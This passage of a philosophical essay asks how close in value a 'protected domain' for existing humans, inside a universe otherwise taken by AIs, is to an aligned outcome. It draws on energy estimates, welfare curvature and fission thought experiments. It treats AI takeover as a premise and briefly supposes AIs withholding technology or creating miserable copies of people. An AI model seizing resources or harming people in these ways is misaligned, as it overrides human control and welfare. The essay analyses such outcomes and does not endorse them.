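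## Estimates of what more resources and enhancement could add to a life

People in the domain with life extension live as long as they would have in the aligned outcome, so they lose no years of life. But the AIs have the rest of the universe. Someone with a whole galaxy might live hardly any better than someone with a comfortable share of one star, or so much better that the share would look worthless by comparison.

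### Bostrom's two cases

Bostrom set out both possibilities in section IV of *Astronomical Waste*. If nobody now alive will survive long enough to use much of the universe, existing people lose nothing when AIs take the galaxies, and extinction harms them mainly by cutting about 40 years from each life. Bostrom thought that this loss, across the six billion people alive when he wrote, would be a very large disaster, but on roughly the same scale as world poverty, hunger and disease.

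But some people now alive might survive to benefit from expansion into space. Bostrom thought it unreasonable to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs below about 1 percent, because technological forecasts have such a poor record. The value of that chance depends on how quickly extra resources stop helping. Bill Gates does not seem dramatically better off than many people of far more modest means, which suggests that extra resources stop helping quite soon. But Gates can't buy a larger mind or another thousand years of life, and future technology might make both possible. Bostrom saw no clear reason why the value of additional health and mental power must fall sharply above some level. If it doesn't, even a small chance of cosmic expansion is astronomically valuable to people now alive, who might live for billions of subjective years with greatly expanded capacities.

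The 1 percent doesn't affect the comparison between the two outcomes, because the aligned outcome already includes the technology. If returns never diminish, the protected domain is nearly worthless by comparison, even to someone who counts only existing people.

### The energy available to each person

Energy gives a rough measure of the resources in each outcome. The Sun's output is 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, or about 5 × 10¹⁶ watts for each of 8 billion people. Average energy use today, including industry and transport, is about 2,400 watts per person. Everyone in the domain could therefore have about 20 trillion times as much energy as the average person uses now.

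For the aligned outcome, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculate in *Eternity in six hours* that probes launched at 99 percent of the speed of light could reach about 4.13 billion galaxies. *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations and the cosmological expansion* (2015) uses a round figure of 10¹¹ stars per galaxy, which gives about 4 × 10²⁰ stars. If existing people divided these equally and each star shone like the Sun, each person would have 4 × 10²⁰ times as much power as in the domain.

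This multiple is probably too high. At half the speed of light, probes could reach only 116 million galaxies, about 36 times fewer. Armstrong and Sandberg give the Milky Way 2.5 × 10¹¹ stars, which would raise the total, but most stars are much dimmer than the Sun. They also assume that collectors would convert only a third of the light into useful power, but this would reduce both outcomes by the same factor and leave the multiple unchanged.

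Distance causes further losses, because the expansion of space eventually carries separate groups of galaxies out of contact. According to *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022), the share of a civilisation's final volume that will ever be able to signal the home galaxy is 1 ÷ (1 + v)³, where v is the speed at which the civilisation spreads, as a fraction of the speed of light. That share is half when v is about 0.26 and 13 percent when v is 0.99. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) calculates that hauling distant matter home would use up all but about 35 percent of the mass within reach, or all but 7.7 percent if colonisation took place at the speed of light.

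These corrections might together reduce the multiple a thousandfold, to 4 × 10¹⁷, but having that many fewer stars would hardly affect the conclusions below.

Ordinary lives need almost none of this energy, so people in the domain would die from accidents or illness long before they ran short of it. One second of a person's share of sunlight in the domain, if stored without loss, would power life at today's rate for about 630,000 years. A lifespan of 1,400 years would need about two thousandths of a second of that sunlight. Gustafsson and Kosonen's *Prudential Longtermism* uses a higher yearly risk of death, 0.13 percent, which is the rate for Americans aged 30. Without ageing, life expectancy at that rate would be about 770 years, and only about two people in a million would live for 10,000 years.

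### From energy to welfare

The share of value kept depends on how energy turns into welfare. The simplest assumption is that welfare rises in proportion to energy, so that twice the energy makes a life twice as good. The domain then keeps about 1 part in 4 × 10²⁰ of the value (2.4 × 10⁻²¹).

If welfare is logarithmic in energy use, each doubling of energy use adds the same amount of welfare. Today's energy use would have to double about 44 times to reach the domain's and about 113 times to reach the aligned outcome's. If welfare at today's level is set to zero, the domain provides 44 ÷ 113, or 39 percent, of the aligned outcome's welfare. If the aligned outcome's energy use is a thousand times smaller, that share rises only to 43 percent.

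The 39 percent figure takes an ordinary modern life as its zero point, so it measures how much of the improvement over today the domain delivers. If the zero point is immediate death, the share is higher, and it depends on how many doublings of resources an ordinary life is worth. We can estimate this from the highest risk of death a person would accept in return for doubling their resources. Someone who would accept at most 10 percent values their present life at nine doublings, and for them the domain's share is 44 percent. At 1 percent, a life is worth 99 doublings and the share is 68 percent. At 0.1 percent, the share is 94 percent. So even with logarithmic welfare, the domain is "nearly as good" for a person who would take hardly any risk to become richer.

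Welfare could also have an upper limit. Suppose 1,000 times today's energy gives a person half the maximum welfare, and more energy brings them ever closer to the maximum. The domain then keeps all but about one part in 20 billion of the value. But a limit helps the domain only if a share of one star is enough to bring people close to it. If each person needed a whole star to get halfway, the domain would keep only about one part in 10 billion of the value.

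Making welfare proportional to energy leads to strange judgements about single lives, though it can seem the natural default. Suppose more energy extends a life, and the value of a life is the sum of its good moments. Then for any long and wonderful life, a sufficiently long life that is barely worth living at every moment would be better. Gustafsson and Kosonen accept this conclusion. They argue that adding a long, barely good stretch to a good life does not make it worse, and that then spreading the welfare evenly over the whole life while slightly raising the average makes it better. The resulting life is barely good throughout but still better than the original.

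Many people would rather not judge a life by adding up the value of its stages, but the alternatives are difficult too. *The (im)possibility of prudence* (Moreno, 2025) shows that an impossibility theorem about comparing populations also applies to the successive stages of one person's life, so any way of ranking lives of different lengths and qualities has to give up some principle that seems compelling.

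### Evidence about diminishing returns

The curvature parameter γ, used earlier for years of life, can also describe how quickly returns to energy diminish. Welfare is proportional to energy when γ is 0, is logarithmic in energy when γ is 1, and has an upper limit when γ is above 1. In the table, life at today's energy use is the zero point.

| γ | Share of value kept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 × 10⁻²¹ |
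| 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0.9 | 0.8% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 1.1 | 95% |
| 1.26 | 99.97% |

Layard, Mayraz and Nickell estimated γ for income at 1.26 in *The Marginal Utility of Income* (2008). They compared income with reported happiness in surveys covering more than 50 countries, and estimates from individual surveys ranged from 1.19 to 1.34. Anywhere in that range, the domain keeps more than 99 percent of the value.

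Relying on this would be rash. Most people in such surveys have incomes within a factor of about a thousand of each other, whereas the domain offers 10¹³ times today's energy use and the aligned outcome nearly 10³⁴ times. Over such a wide range, raising γ from 0.9 to 1.1 raises the share from under 1 percent to 95 percent, and nobody knows whether one value of γ holds throughout. Happiness scales also have a top score, so a person a thousand times happier than anyone alive today could report only a ten out of ten.

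An estimate of 1.26 also implies that everything above today's standard of living, up to owning the universe, is worth only about six times as much as the first doubling of income. That may be right for what money buys now, such as bigger houses and better holidays, but it is much less convincing if resources can provide new kinds of experience or more time to have them. If energy could provide subjective years of life, the milder curvature that Bostrom applies to lifespan might be a better choice. With his middle value of 0.26, the share falls to about 10⁻¹⁵.

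### What enhancement could buy

Bostrom cites an estimate that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and he estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁷ or fewer. One star could therefore run 10²⁵ simulated brains at about 38 watts each. A real brain uses about 20 watts, so the estimate doesn't assume extraordinary efficiency. If 8 billion people divided the Sun's computing power equally, each would have the computing power of about 10¹⁵ human brains.

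People could use some of their share of the Sun's energy to think faster. A person who became a simulated mind running a million times faster than a brain would live through 1.4 billion subjective years in 1,400 calendar years. This would take less than a billionth of their share. Existing people could therefore have the "billions of subjective years" that make cosmic expansion sound so valuable to them within the protected domain, if the AIs supply the technology or let humans develop it.

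The speed of a mind has physical limits, however. Nerve cells work on a scale of milliseconds, while light takes about half a nanosecond to cross a brain-sized object. A computer the size of a brain could plausibly run a million times faster than a brain, but running a trillion times faster would require a far smaller machine. Beyond some point, more energy can only make a mind larger, not faster.

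A larger mind could hold more memories, follow more complicated ideas, and perhaps feel things that no human can. It might also be less prone to boredom over a very long life. The philosopher Larry Temkin worries about such boredom because he has played his favourite rock records so often that they no longer give him much pleasure. Gustafsson and Kosonen advise him to "Try some new music". An enhanced listener could also enjoy music too complex for any present human to follow.

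Growth of this kind eventually has to stop because, as Nesov argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a fixed amount of matter can do only so much computation. A person with an equal share of the Sun could have the capacity of 10¹⁵ brains, while an AI with a star to itself could have the capacity of 10²⁵.

Whether the gap is bad for that person depends on what they want. If they want to understand mathematics or love their family, they would have vastly more capacity for it than anyone has ever had. But they could never equal the most capable minds in the universe, and if they wanted that, no amount of comfort would make up for falling short. The aligned outcome at least leaves people free to try for equality, though it doesn't guarantee it, since the superintelligent AIs that serve people might still have larger minds than any of them.

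### How much of the universe one person could use

Nesov also mentions a limit that works in the domain's favour. Parts of a mind have to communicate, and signals between stars are slow. Delays could be long even around one star. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a swarm of solar collectors at about Mercury's distance from the Sun. Light would take more than six minutes to cross it, which would feel like 12 years to a mind running a million times faster than a brain. The nearest other star is 4.2 light years away, so a signal would seem to take over four million years to arrive.

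A galaxy probably could not be part of one mind under those conditions. If the largest useful mind fits around a single star, existing people need only 8 billion stars, one each, which is about a thirtieth of the Milky Way. The billions of other galaxies would be useful to them mainly as fuel for the distant future. People could also send copies of themselves to distant stars, though whether a copy's life counts as one's own is a separate question.

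Travel time also limits which resources existing people could use. Light takes 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, and most reachable galaxies are billions of light years away. With an average remaining life of 1,400 years, essentially nobody now alive would survive long enough to reach Andromeda. Bostrom's first case therefore covers nearly the whole universe unless people also become very hard to kill, perhaps by storing backups of their minds. Without backups, existing people could benefit only from stars within a few thousand light years. Perhaps 30 million stars lie within 1,400 light years.

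Existing people might also have to share with everyone born later. Suppose humanity settles Bostrom's ten billion biological humans around each star and divides the energy equally. Each person would have 3.8 × 10¹⁶ watts, slightly less than the 8 billion people in the domain would have if they had no children. On the total view, the main reason to want the galaxies is to fill them with people, but doing so could use up everything existing people stood to gain.

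The table shows how much these possibilities matter. Its zero point is life at today's energy use, and "multiple" means a person's resources in the aligned outcome divided by their resources in the domain.

| What an existing person gets in the aligned outcome | Multiple | Share, welfare proportional to energy | Share, logarithmic welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equal share with ten billion people per star | 0.8 | 125% | 101% |
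| An equal share of the stars within 1,400 light years | 3 × 10⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 64% |
| One star | 8 × 10⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 57% |
| An equal share of every reachable star | 4 × 10²⁰ | 2.4 × 10⁻²¹ | 39% |

If welfare has an upper limit that people can nearly reach with 1,000 times today's energy or a little more, the share is close to 100 percent in every row.

### Whether the enhanced person is still the same person

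A being with the capacity of a quadrillion brains might have a magnificent life. On a view that covers only existing people, that life counts only if it belongs to one of them, or at least matters to one of them in the way their own future does. If becoming such a being amounts to being replaced by it, the benefits go to someone new and so do not count.

The philosopher Nicholas Agar argues in *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014) that enhancement far beyond human norms threatens people's identities, although he accepts more moderate improvements. A case in McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* illustrates this worry. A 20-year-old has a disease that will kill them within five years. A treatment would give them decades of happy life but erase their memories and radically change their personality. McMahan expects most people to be at least doubtful about taking it. The added decades would be good for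 whoever lives them, but the patient has little reason to look forward to them as their own.

Bostrom takes the more optimistic side in *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008). Children grow into adults with capacities they could not have imagined, and nobody thinks growing up kills them. He suggests that people could survive much larger changes if the changes were gradual and voluntary, added to their old abilities, and preserved most of their memories, basic desires and relationships. This seems right for the early steps, but it is less clear that a person's memories and friendships would still matter much to a mind in which they took up one part in a quadrillion.

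Gustafsson and Kosonen distinguish two relations between a person and their future self. Psychological connectedness is direct, as when someone remembers an experience. Psychological continuity needs only an overlapping chain of such connections, so a woman alive today could be continuous with her 5,000-year-old self even if that later self remembered nothing of her life now. People have little stake in the distant future if connectedness is what matters, but they could have an enormous one if continuity matters just as much however long the chain is.

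On an intermediate view, continuity weakens with each link. Suppose each year's self keeps a fraction w of the psychology of the year before, and every year is equally good. An endless life is then worth w ÷ (1 − w) years from today's standpoint, or 99 years if people keep 99 percent each year. Gustafsson and Kosonen calculate that the time after the first century would be worth 10,000 times as much as that century only if people kept 99.9999 percent each year.

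They note that rising welfare could make up for fading connections. If connections fade by 1 percent a year and welfare grows by 2 percent, each year counts for more than the last. But welfare can't grow at a constant rate for long if that growth depends on acquiring new stars. A civilisation can't expand faster than light, so the volume it occupies grows at most with the cube of time. Connections shrink by a fixed percentage every year, so the loss eventually outweighs the gains from expansion.

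We can estimate the effect from the density of stars near the Sun, about one per 250 cubic light years. Suppose humanity expands at the speed of light, people can use each star's energy as soon as they reach it, and welfare is proportional to energy. If connections fade by 1 percent a year, the aligned outcome is worth about 100,000 times as much to an existing person as the domain, rather than 4 × 10²⁰ times. The domain's share is still tiny. But almost all of the difference comes from stars within a couple of thousand light years, and other galaxies contribute practically nothing.

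Limits on identity therefore tend to bring the outcomes closer together. If nobody could remain themselves beyond a thousandfold enhancement, everyone in the domain could reach that limit with a tiny part of their share of the Sun. The outcomes would also be closer together if simulated minds turn out not to be conscious. Gustafsson and Kosonen point out that an unconscious simulation would be worthless to the person it copies if only experiences make a life good. They also discuss gradually replacing parts of the brain with digital equivalents, which might preserve a single stream of consciousness, but only if the digital parts can support consciousness. If they can't, people would remain biological, and it is hard to see how any of them could use 20 trillion times today's energy, let alone more.

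### Diminishing returns as the main point of dispute

In a comment on Barnett's (2023) forum post *What is the current most representative EA AI x-risk argument?*, Ryan Greenblatt argued on 20 December 2023 that disagreements of this kind have less to do with person-affecting ethics than people think. In his view, someone who counted only existing people but thought that more resources were always proportionally better would probably want to spend much of the universe on happy copies of those people. Hardly anyone with person-affecting sympathies wants that. He thinks such people usually mean that they care about the preferences of people now alive, with diminishing returns, and that the diminishing returns are the real crux.

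The figures above largely support him. If only people now alive count, the share ranges from about 10⁻²¹ to almost 1, depending on how welfare responds to resources. Accepting a person-affecting view therefore does not settle whether the protected domain is nearly as good as the aligned outcome.

If future people count in full, diminishing returns alone don't make the two outcomes close in value either, because humanity can create more people instead of giving more to each. With ten billion people around every star, everyone in the aligned outcome would live about as well as people in the domain, and there would be about 5 × 10²⁰ times as many of them. The domain would then have about 2 × 10⁻²¹ of the aligned outcome's value, however quickly returns diminish within a life. To rank the two outcomes close together, a person has to leave out those additional people and also think that existing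 people would gain little from more than their share of one star.

Greenblatt cares about how the whole universe is used and calls pure person-affecting views very implausible. He also thinks that all humans should be able to live for as long as they want, and that a trillionth of all resources would easily allow this and some continuity of human civilisation, though he is sympathetic to a thousandth or a millionth. A trillionth is about 400 million stars, or one for every 20 people now alive. With logarithmic welfare and today's energy use as the zero point, a protected domain of that size would keep 65 percent of the value instead of 39. To keep 90 percent, existing people would need about 0.04 percent of the reachable stars, or more than a million galaxies.

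## Thought experiments about copying and dividing people

Even if a single mind can use only about one star, copies of that mind could use every star within reach. If a copy's life is good for the original person in the way that person's own future is, then people alive today could benefit from every galaxy humanity acquires, no matter how quickly returns diminish within one life. Philosophers approach the question of whether a copy's life is good for the original in this way through cases of fission, in which one person divides into two or more successors, each continuous with the original.

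### A divided brain and an uploaded mind

Parfit's best-known case involves dividing a person's brain. People have survived strokes that disabled half of the brain, and it seems that a person could in principle survive having their brain moved into another body. So a person could presumably survive the transplant of one half, even if the other half were lost. Now suppose surgeons transplant both halves, each into a different body. Two people wake up, usually called Lefty and Righty, and both have the original's character and seem to remember the original's life.

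The two people who wake up can't both be the original, since they are different people, and neither has a better claim than the other. Parfit concluded that the original is neither of them, but he didn't think this was like dying. If only Lefty had woken up, everyone would have called the operation a success. "How could a double success be a failure?" he asked. As Parfit (1993) summarises the argument, the original's relation to each successor contains what matters even though that relation isn't identity, so identity cannot be what matters.

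In the digital counterpart, a computer simulates someone's brain from a scan. Running a second simulation requires only more hardware. But unlike surgery, scanning leaves no part of the original brain in the successor. Parfit's *The unimportance of identity* describes a dispute about a similar case, teletransportation, in which a machine scans a traveller on Earth and builds a replica on Mars. Some people think this is just the fastest way to travel, while others think the traveller makes a terrible mistake. Parfit's argument about the divided brain doesn't settle the dispute, because someone can accept the argument and still insist that enough of the original brain must continue.

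Gustafsson and Kosonen suggest a biological method for people who care about an unbroken stream of consciousness. Surgeons would divide a brain, complete each half with a replica of the missing half, and repeat the process on both resulting people. Sixty-seven rounds would produce more than 10²⁰ successors.

### How division could fill the universe

Anyone who holds that only existing or necessary people count must decide whether the successors of someone who divides are among them. Suppose they are, because each continues the life of someone who exists whatever anyone chooses. Successors can divide too, so the number of people who count is limited only by the resources available to run them. Existing people could then fill the universe with their successors, and cosmic resources would matter on a person-affecting view in much the same way as they do on the total view. This argument applies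 only if the resources go to successors of people alive today, since minds designed from scratch would still not be existing or necessary people.

Gustafsson and Kosonen reach a similar conclusion from self-interest. If successors are good for the person they came from, each successor also has a reason to want successors of its own, so their number would grow very quickly and everyone would compete for computing power. They suggest that successors could avoid this by merging again from time to time, so that everyone's interests largely overlapped.

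Copying also keeps death and fading psychological connections from limiting what existing people could gain from distant stars. A stored scan doesn't change over time, so a simulation started from it on arrival would be as psychologically close to the person at the time of the scan as that person would be the next morning.

### Anna, Lefty and Righty

Thornley tests person-affecting views with a thought experiment about Anna, whose brain can be surgically divided. In the table, Anna's figure covers her whole life if she isn't split, and only her life before the operation if she is. The other figures cover her successors' lives after the operation.

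| Person | No Split | Split A | Split B | Split C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80 | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| Lefty | – | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Righty | – | 100 | 10 | 60 |

In Thornley's Fission case, the choice is between No Split and Split A. If Lefty and Righty are both extra, only Anna's good life creates a requirement, and she has 80 if she doesn't split and 70 if she does. Hard views then forbid the operation, and soft views at least permit refusing it. Thornley finds this hard to believe, because Split A seems better for Anna. Splitting would clearly be better for her if only Lefty survived, and it is hard to see how Righty's survival could harm her. A person-affecting view should not forbid what is best for the one person it is supposed to protect, especially when her successors also have wonderful lives.

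Treating only Lefty or only Righty as the extra person would be arbitrary, because the two halves of the brain could be alike in every relevant respect.

A more natural compromise gives each successor half weight. Someone could justify this by saying that each is half-extra, or by saying that exactly one is extra but it is indeterminate which, and treating the indeterminacy like a coin toss. The compromise works in Fission, where Split A scores 70 + 50 + 50 = 170. But it fails in Benign A-Fission, where the options are No Split, Split B and Split C. Split C scores 10 + 30 + 30 = 70 and No Split scores 80, so the compromise seems to imply that Anna should not split.

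Thornley argues that Split C is nevertheless better for Anna. With Lefty alone, Split B would give her 10 followed by 90, which is better than the 80 she gets in No Split. Adding Righty, who also has a good life, makes it no worse, and Anna would have no reason to bribe the surgeon to drop the right half of her brain. In moving from Split B to Split C, Lefty loses 30 and Righty gains 50. If Split C is better for Anna than Split B, and Split B is better than No Split, then Split C is better than No Split.

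Perhaps Anna has a fixed amount of concern for her future and must divide it among her successors. Thornley replies with a case in which only Lefty will exist, with a welfare of −100, unless Anna adds Righty. Righty would have a welfare of −10, but adding him would lower Lefty's to −180. This would raise average welfare from −100 to −95 but nearly double the total suffering.

That leaves the answer that neither successor is extra, so both count in full.

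### What follows if every successor counts

Most person-affecting theories add up the welfare of the people who count. Thornley shows that if those people include successors, these theories face the same problems as the total view. In Repugnant Fission, the world contains only people at the start of wonderful lives. We can leave them alone or immediately split each of them into many successors whose lives are barely worth living. If a wonderful life is worth 100 and a barely good one is worth 1, these theories imply that we must split each person into 101 successors.

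Fission Sacrifice concerns a species that reproduces a little like amoebae. People divide after 70 years. One successor dies soon afterwards, and the other lives another 70 years before dividing again. If the species survives for a very long time, there will be 10¹⁷ wonderful stretches of life, each belonging to a successor of someone alive now. The present generation can make that future more likely through the same sacrifice as in Thornley's example about humanity lasting a billion years. Dividing 8 billion people by 10¹⁷ shows that they must make it for an increase in probability of only about one in 12 million. (Thornley's own figure is ten times as high, which makes little difference to the argument.)

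These theories can also require creating a happy successor of one person rather than relieving another person's suffering. Thornley concludes that anyone who holds a person-affecting view must either ignore what is good for Anna or accept the kinds of verdict that made people reject the total view.

A commenter on the forum page for Thornley's paper found Repugnant Fission much less troubling than the original problem because it is worse for no one. The commenter compared it to swapping a wonderful life for a very long, barely good one, and attributed any problem with that swap to adding up the value of each moment in a life.

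Thornley answers that the successors' interests matter too, and that each of them is continuous with someone who could have had a wonderful life. On Fission Sacrifice, he admits he has no more arguments and says only that it seems no better to him for the distant beneficiaries to be successors of the people who make the sacrifice. The reader's defence seems fair, but it doesn't help someone who wants to rank the protected domain close to the aligned outcome. If having many successors is good for existing people, they lose nearly all of that good in the domain.

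### Fission as death

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to say that Anna ceases to exist when she divides. Gustafsson (2018), in *Non-branching personal persistence*, explains why many theories of identity come close to saying this. Continuity can hold between one person and many, so a theory that bases identity on continuity usually needs a clause to rule out branching. If Anna ceases to exist, Lefty and Righty are new people, and they count as extra people on a person-affecting view.

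Under this answer, existing people would gain little from the galaxies beyond what each could use in an undivided life. If the domain was nearly as good without copying, it remains so. But a strict version of the clause implies, awkwardly, that if AIs secretly ran a copy of a woman in another galaxy, she would cease to exist without noticing anything. A clause that applies only when two successors have equally good claims avoids this, since the woman with the original brain has the better claim.

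Parfit raises the more serious difficulty. Even if Anna ceases to exist and Lefty is a new person, Anna keeps everything that made survival worth wanting, so Lefty's life could still be good for her. Savage disputes this in *What Matters in Survival* (2018). She argues that even if identity doesn't matter, existing as a single person over time does, so division destroys something important. This would answer Thornley directly, because Split A would no longer be better for Anna. But anyone who takes this position still has to explain why Righty's existence makes Lefty's survival worth less to Anna.

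### Several people in one body

Multiple occupancy, a view associated with the philosopher David Lewis, holds that Lefty and Righty both existed before the operation and shared a body until it separated them. Noonan (2023), in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, defends the view partly because it implies that nobody dies. He applies it to a puzzle from Jacob Ross about choosing between having one successor who suffers ten years of torture and having two who suffer ten and nine years, with a coin toss deciding who gets the shorter term. A self-interested original might expect 9.5 years with two successors and prefer that option. Noonan replies that no single person has this expectation, because if two people emerge, both existed all along. On his view, the second is an additional victim.

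On this view, the number of people now alive depends on how often they will later divide. If the aligned outcome gives each existing person 10²⁰ successors and the domain gives each a million, at most a million of the people in each body exist in both outcomes. A necessitarian could treat the rest as extra people and still judge the two outcomes close in value. But nothing determines which million exist in both, much as nothing made Lefty rather than Righty the one who counts.

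On a revised version, all the possible successors exist whether or not the division happens. Each branch in the domain would then hold 10¹⁴ people, all enjoying the same life. Since each of them would be only slightly better off in the aligned outcome, the domain stays nearly as good. Thornley objects with the case of a woman whose life will have a welfare of −100 unless surgeons immediately split her into two people at −99. On the revised version, the split is an improvement for two people, but on a more natural reading it nearly doubles the suffering.

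Multiple occupancy also affects what people owe each other before anyone divides. In *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age* (2015), Briggs and Nolan imagine six people about to share a pie, one of whom is scheduled to divide into a hundred people next week. If the other five gave up their slices, they would lose 160 units of enjoyment in total, but the hundred people who already share the sixth body would gain 31 units each, or 3,100 in total. If every person counts, the sixth gets the whole pie. In a future where AI makes it possible to copy people, someone who had scheduled a million copies could claim the same privilege over a neighbour who wanted none.

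Briggs and Nolan suggest avoiding this by adding up the welfare of moments of life instead of persons. The pie is then shared six ways, because only six sets of experiences take place at the table. But after the division, every branch has its own moments and counts in full, so the domain falls far behind again.

One could also say that Lefty and Righty are both Anna, who now has two bodies. Thornley points out that, on this view, she could unwittingly play tennis against herself, and harming Lefty to help Righty might be no more objectionable than harming Anna on Monday to help her on Tuesday.

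### Whether more successors are better

The remaining ways to avoid the conclusion involve accepting that successors are good for the original person but denying that their welfare simply adds up. On the average view, division is as good for the person as an equal chance of becoming each successor, so two successors with equally good lives are no better than one.

Gustafsson and Kosonen (2022), in *Do Lefty and Righty Matter More Than Lefty Alone?*, argue that having two successors is better for the original person than having one. Suppose Lefty lives for 40 years after the operation and Righty doesn't survive. If Righty instead lives for 20 years, the original person still has everything they had in Lefty and gains another successor with a good life, so the outcome is at least as good for them. If Righty gets 40 years instead of 20, the outcome is better for them than it was with 20. The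 argument assumes that what the original person has in Lefty doesn't depend on what happens to Righty, which Savage would deny.

The average view has its own problems with bad lives. In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen compare having three successors with welfare levels of 13, 1 and 1 to having two with levels of 13 and −1. The averages are 5 and 6, so the average view ranks the second outcome higher, even though it has one miserable successor in place of two whose lives are worth living.

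Gustafsson and Kosonen acknowledge that their case against averaging does not prove that a million successors are a million times as good as one, since the value of a whole need not be the sum of the values of its parts. Someone could hold, for example, that a few very good lives are better than any number of mediocre ones.

The forum reader proposed two rules of this sort. The first counts only the best-off successor, at least where no successor has a bad life. In Anna's case, it gives 100 for Split B, 80 for No Split and 70 for Split C. The second gives each additional successor less weight than the one before, which caps the total.

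Thornley replies that defenders of the total view can use such rules too. If each later successor adds less value than the one before, each later person could as well, and an impersonal view would avoid the same problems without giving special weight to people who already exist. Someone who adopts such a rule can consistently rank the domain close to the aligned outcome. But if the rule applied to everyone, eight billion good lives might be nearly as valuable as 10¹⁵, and the domain would look good even to someone who counted future people in full.

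### A million successors against 10²⁰

Suppose the domain can run 10⁶ successors for each existing person, and the aligned outcome can run 10²⁰. The domain's figure is far below the 10¹⁵ or so brains that one person's share of the Sun could power, because the AIs might limit copying. As before, a life is worth 95 in the domain and 100 in the aligned outcome, for both unsplit people and successors. The table ignores the short time before division.

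| How successors count | Domain, per existing person | Aligned outcome, per existing person | Share of value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all, so people stay unsplit | 95 | 100 | 95% |
| As one person between them (the average view) | 95 | 100 | 95% |
| Only the best-off one counts | 95 | 100 | 95% |
| Each counts for 99% as much as the one before | 9,500 | 10,000 | 95% |
| Each doubling of their number adds as much as one life | about 2,000 | about 6,700 | 29% |
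| Each counts for half | 4.75 × 10⁷ | 5 × 10²¹ | about 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Each counts in full | 9.5 × 10⁷ | 10²² | about 10⁻¹⁴ |

In the last row, existing people should give up a guaranteed domain for a chance of about one in 100 trillion at the aligned outcome, even if everyone dies when the gamble fails. Halving each successor's weight doesn't change this, because it halves the totals for both outcomes. The domain stays nearly as good as the aligned outcome only if the weight of later successors shrinks towards zero fairly quickly as their number grows. If each successor counted for only one part in 100 million less than the one before, the domain would be about 1 percent as good as the aligned outcome.

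If the AIs withheld the technology for copying, the last row's share would be a million times smaller still. Worse, they could use it to create miserable successors of existing people. On a symmetric view, misery in minds that AIs create from scratch doesn't count, but misery in these successors would if they count in full. About 9.5 million successors per person at a welfare of −10, run by the AIs outside the domain, would cancel out everything good inside it.

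### If few people want copies

Many people would probably not want a million copies of themselves, let alone 10²⁰. If nobody made copies, the aligned outcome would contain no successors and the domain would keep its 95 percent.

Very little enthusiasm for copying would change this. Suppose one person makes all 10²⁰ copies available to them in the aligned outcome, and everyone else stays unsplit. If all those successors count in full, their welfare is worth more than ten billion times that of the rest of humanity, and the domain keeps less than one part in 10 billion of the value. The summing view gives this result even though 7,999,999,999 people lose almost nothing in the domain. That seems to me a better reason to doubt the summing than to despair of the domain.

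Reluctance to be copied matters more directly if a good life consists in getting what one wants. A woman who doesn't want copies then gains nothing from them, however happy they are, and the possibility of copying doesn't change how good her share of the domain is for her. If welfare consists in good experiences, her reluctance could be a mistake, like turning down a treatment that would have given her many more happy years.

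Her attitude might even determine whether the copies are continuations of her. Briggs and Nolan describe David Braddon-Mitchell and Caroline West's theory that survival depends partly on convention. On this theory, if one society treats teletransportation as a kind of death and another treats it as a convenient way to travel, both are right about themselves. People who regarded their copies as strangers would then have no successors to lose in the domain, while people who regarded copying as a way of living more would lose nearly everything.

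## Cases that count against person-affecting views, and the replies

### A scratched finger

Suppose existing people would live exactly as long and as well in the protected domain as in the aligned outcome. One of them, Maya, can still secure the aligned outcome just by scratching her finger. If she does, another 10¹⁵ people will live wonderful lives across the galaxies. Otherwise, machines that feel nothing will occupy the galaxies.

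In a case adapted from one that Thornley credits to a referee, there will be no future generations unless Maya scratches her finger. On a hard view, she must not scratch it, because the scratch would make an existing person slightly worse off, and good lives for extra people can never justify that. On a soft view, she may scratch it, but she does nothing wrong if she can't be bothered. The number of future lives doesn't change either verdict. Strong actualism gives a different but unhelpful verdict, requiring Maya to scratch her finger only if she is in fact going to.

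If only existing people count and the scratch subtracts a thousandth of a point, the domain keeps very slightly more than 100 percent of the value. Wide views could give a different result if people born later in the domain had worse lives than their counterparts elsewhere, so we also assume that people in the domain have no more children.

One of the main attractions of person-affecting views is that they protect existing people from the enormous sacrifices that the total view can demand. The case is awkward for these views because the sacrifice is only a scratch, which is too small for anyone to need that protection.

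A defender can appeal to reasons unrelated to anyone's welfare, which Thornley's version sets aside. Frick's concern for humanity's survival would justify a scratch in the original case, but not here, since humanity survives in the domain. Maya might instead care about the art and science a larger civilisation would produce. But if those matter enough to require the scratch, the domain lacks something important, and the defender has to say how important.

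Others accept the verdict. Nobody is ever worse off if Maya leaves her finger alone. Lukas Gloor defends a similar position in the comments on *My favourite arguments against person-affecting views* (EJT, 2024), Thornley's forum summary of his case. Gloor thinks a person can reasonably decide to care mainly about those who exist or are sure to exist. They then owe merely possible people only a minimal rule, "don't be a jerk", which excludes choices that disregard those people's interests on every plausible account. He compares this to a parent who devotes most of their effort to humanity at large but would never neglect their own children.

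Refusing to create anyone seems to pass Gloor's test, since an anti-natalist account of possible people's interests would endorse it. Maya could therefore avoid the scratch to her finger. Gloor also denies that anything has value independently of people's interests and goals, so on his view she isn't ignoring an objective fact about which future is better. This view is coherent, but it makes how close the two outcomes are depend on what someone has chosen to care about, so a person who has chosen differently has no reason to agree.

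### An argument about value alone

Tomi Francis, whose argument appears in the same post, tries to show that adding happy people makes the world better. The argument compares three outcomes. In A, a hundred existing people have a welfare of 40 and nobody else exists. In B, the same hundred have 41, and so do ten billion additional people. In C, the hundred have 40 and the ten billion have 100.

B seems better than A, because everyone in A is better off in B and the additional lives are good. C seems better than B, because a hundred people lose one point each while ten billion gain 59 each. So C is better than A, even though the hundred existing people are no better off in it. The argument also applies to Maya's scratch, because both steps would be just as convincing if the hundred had 39.999 in C.

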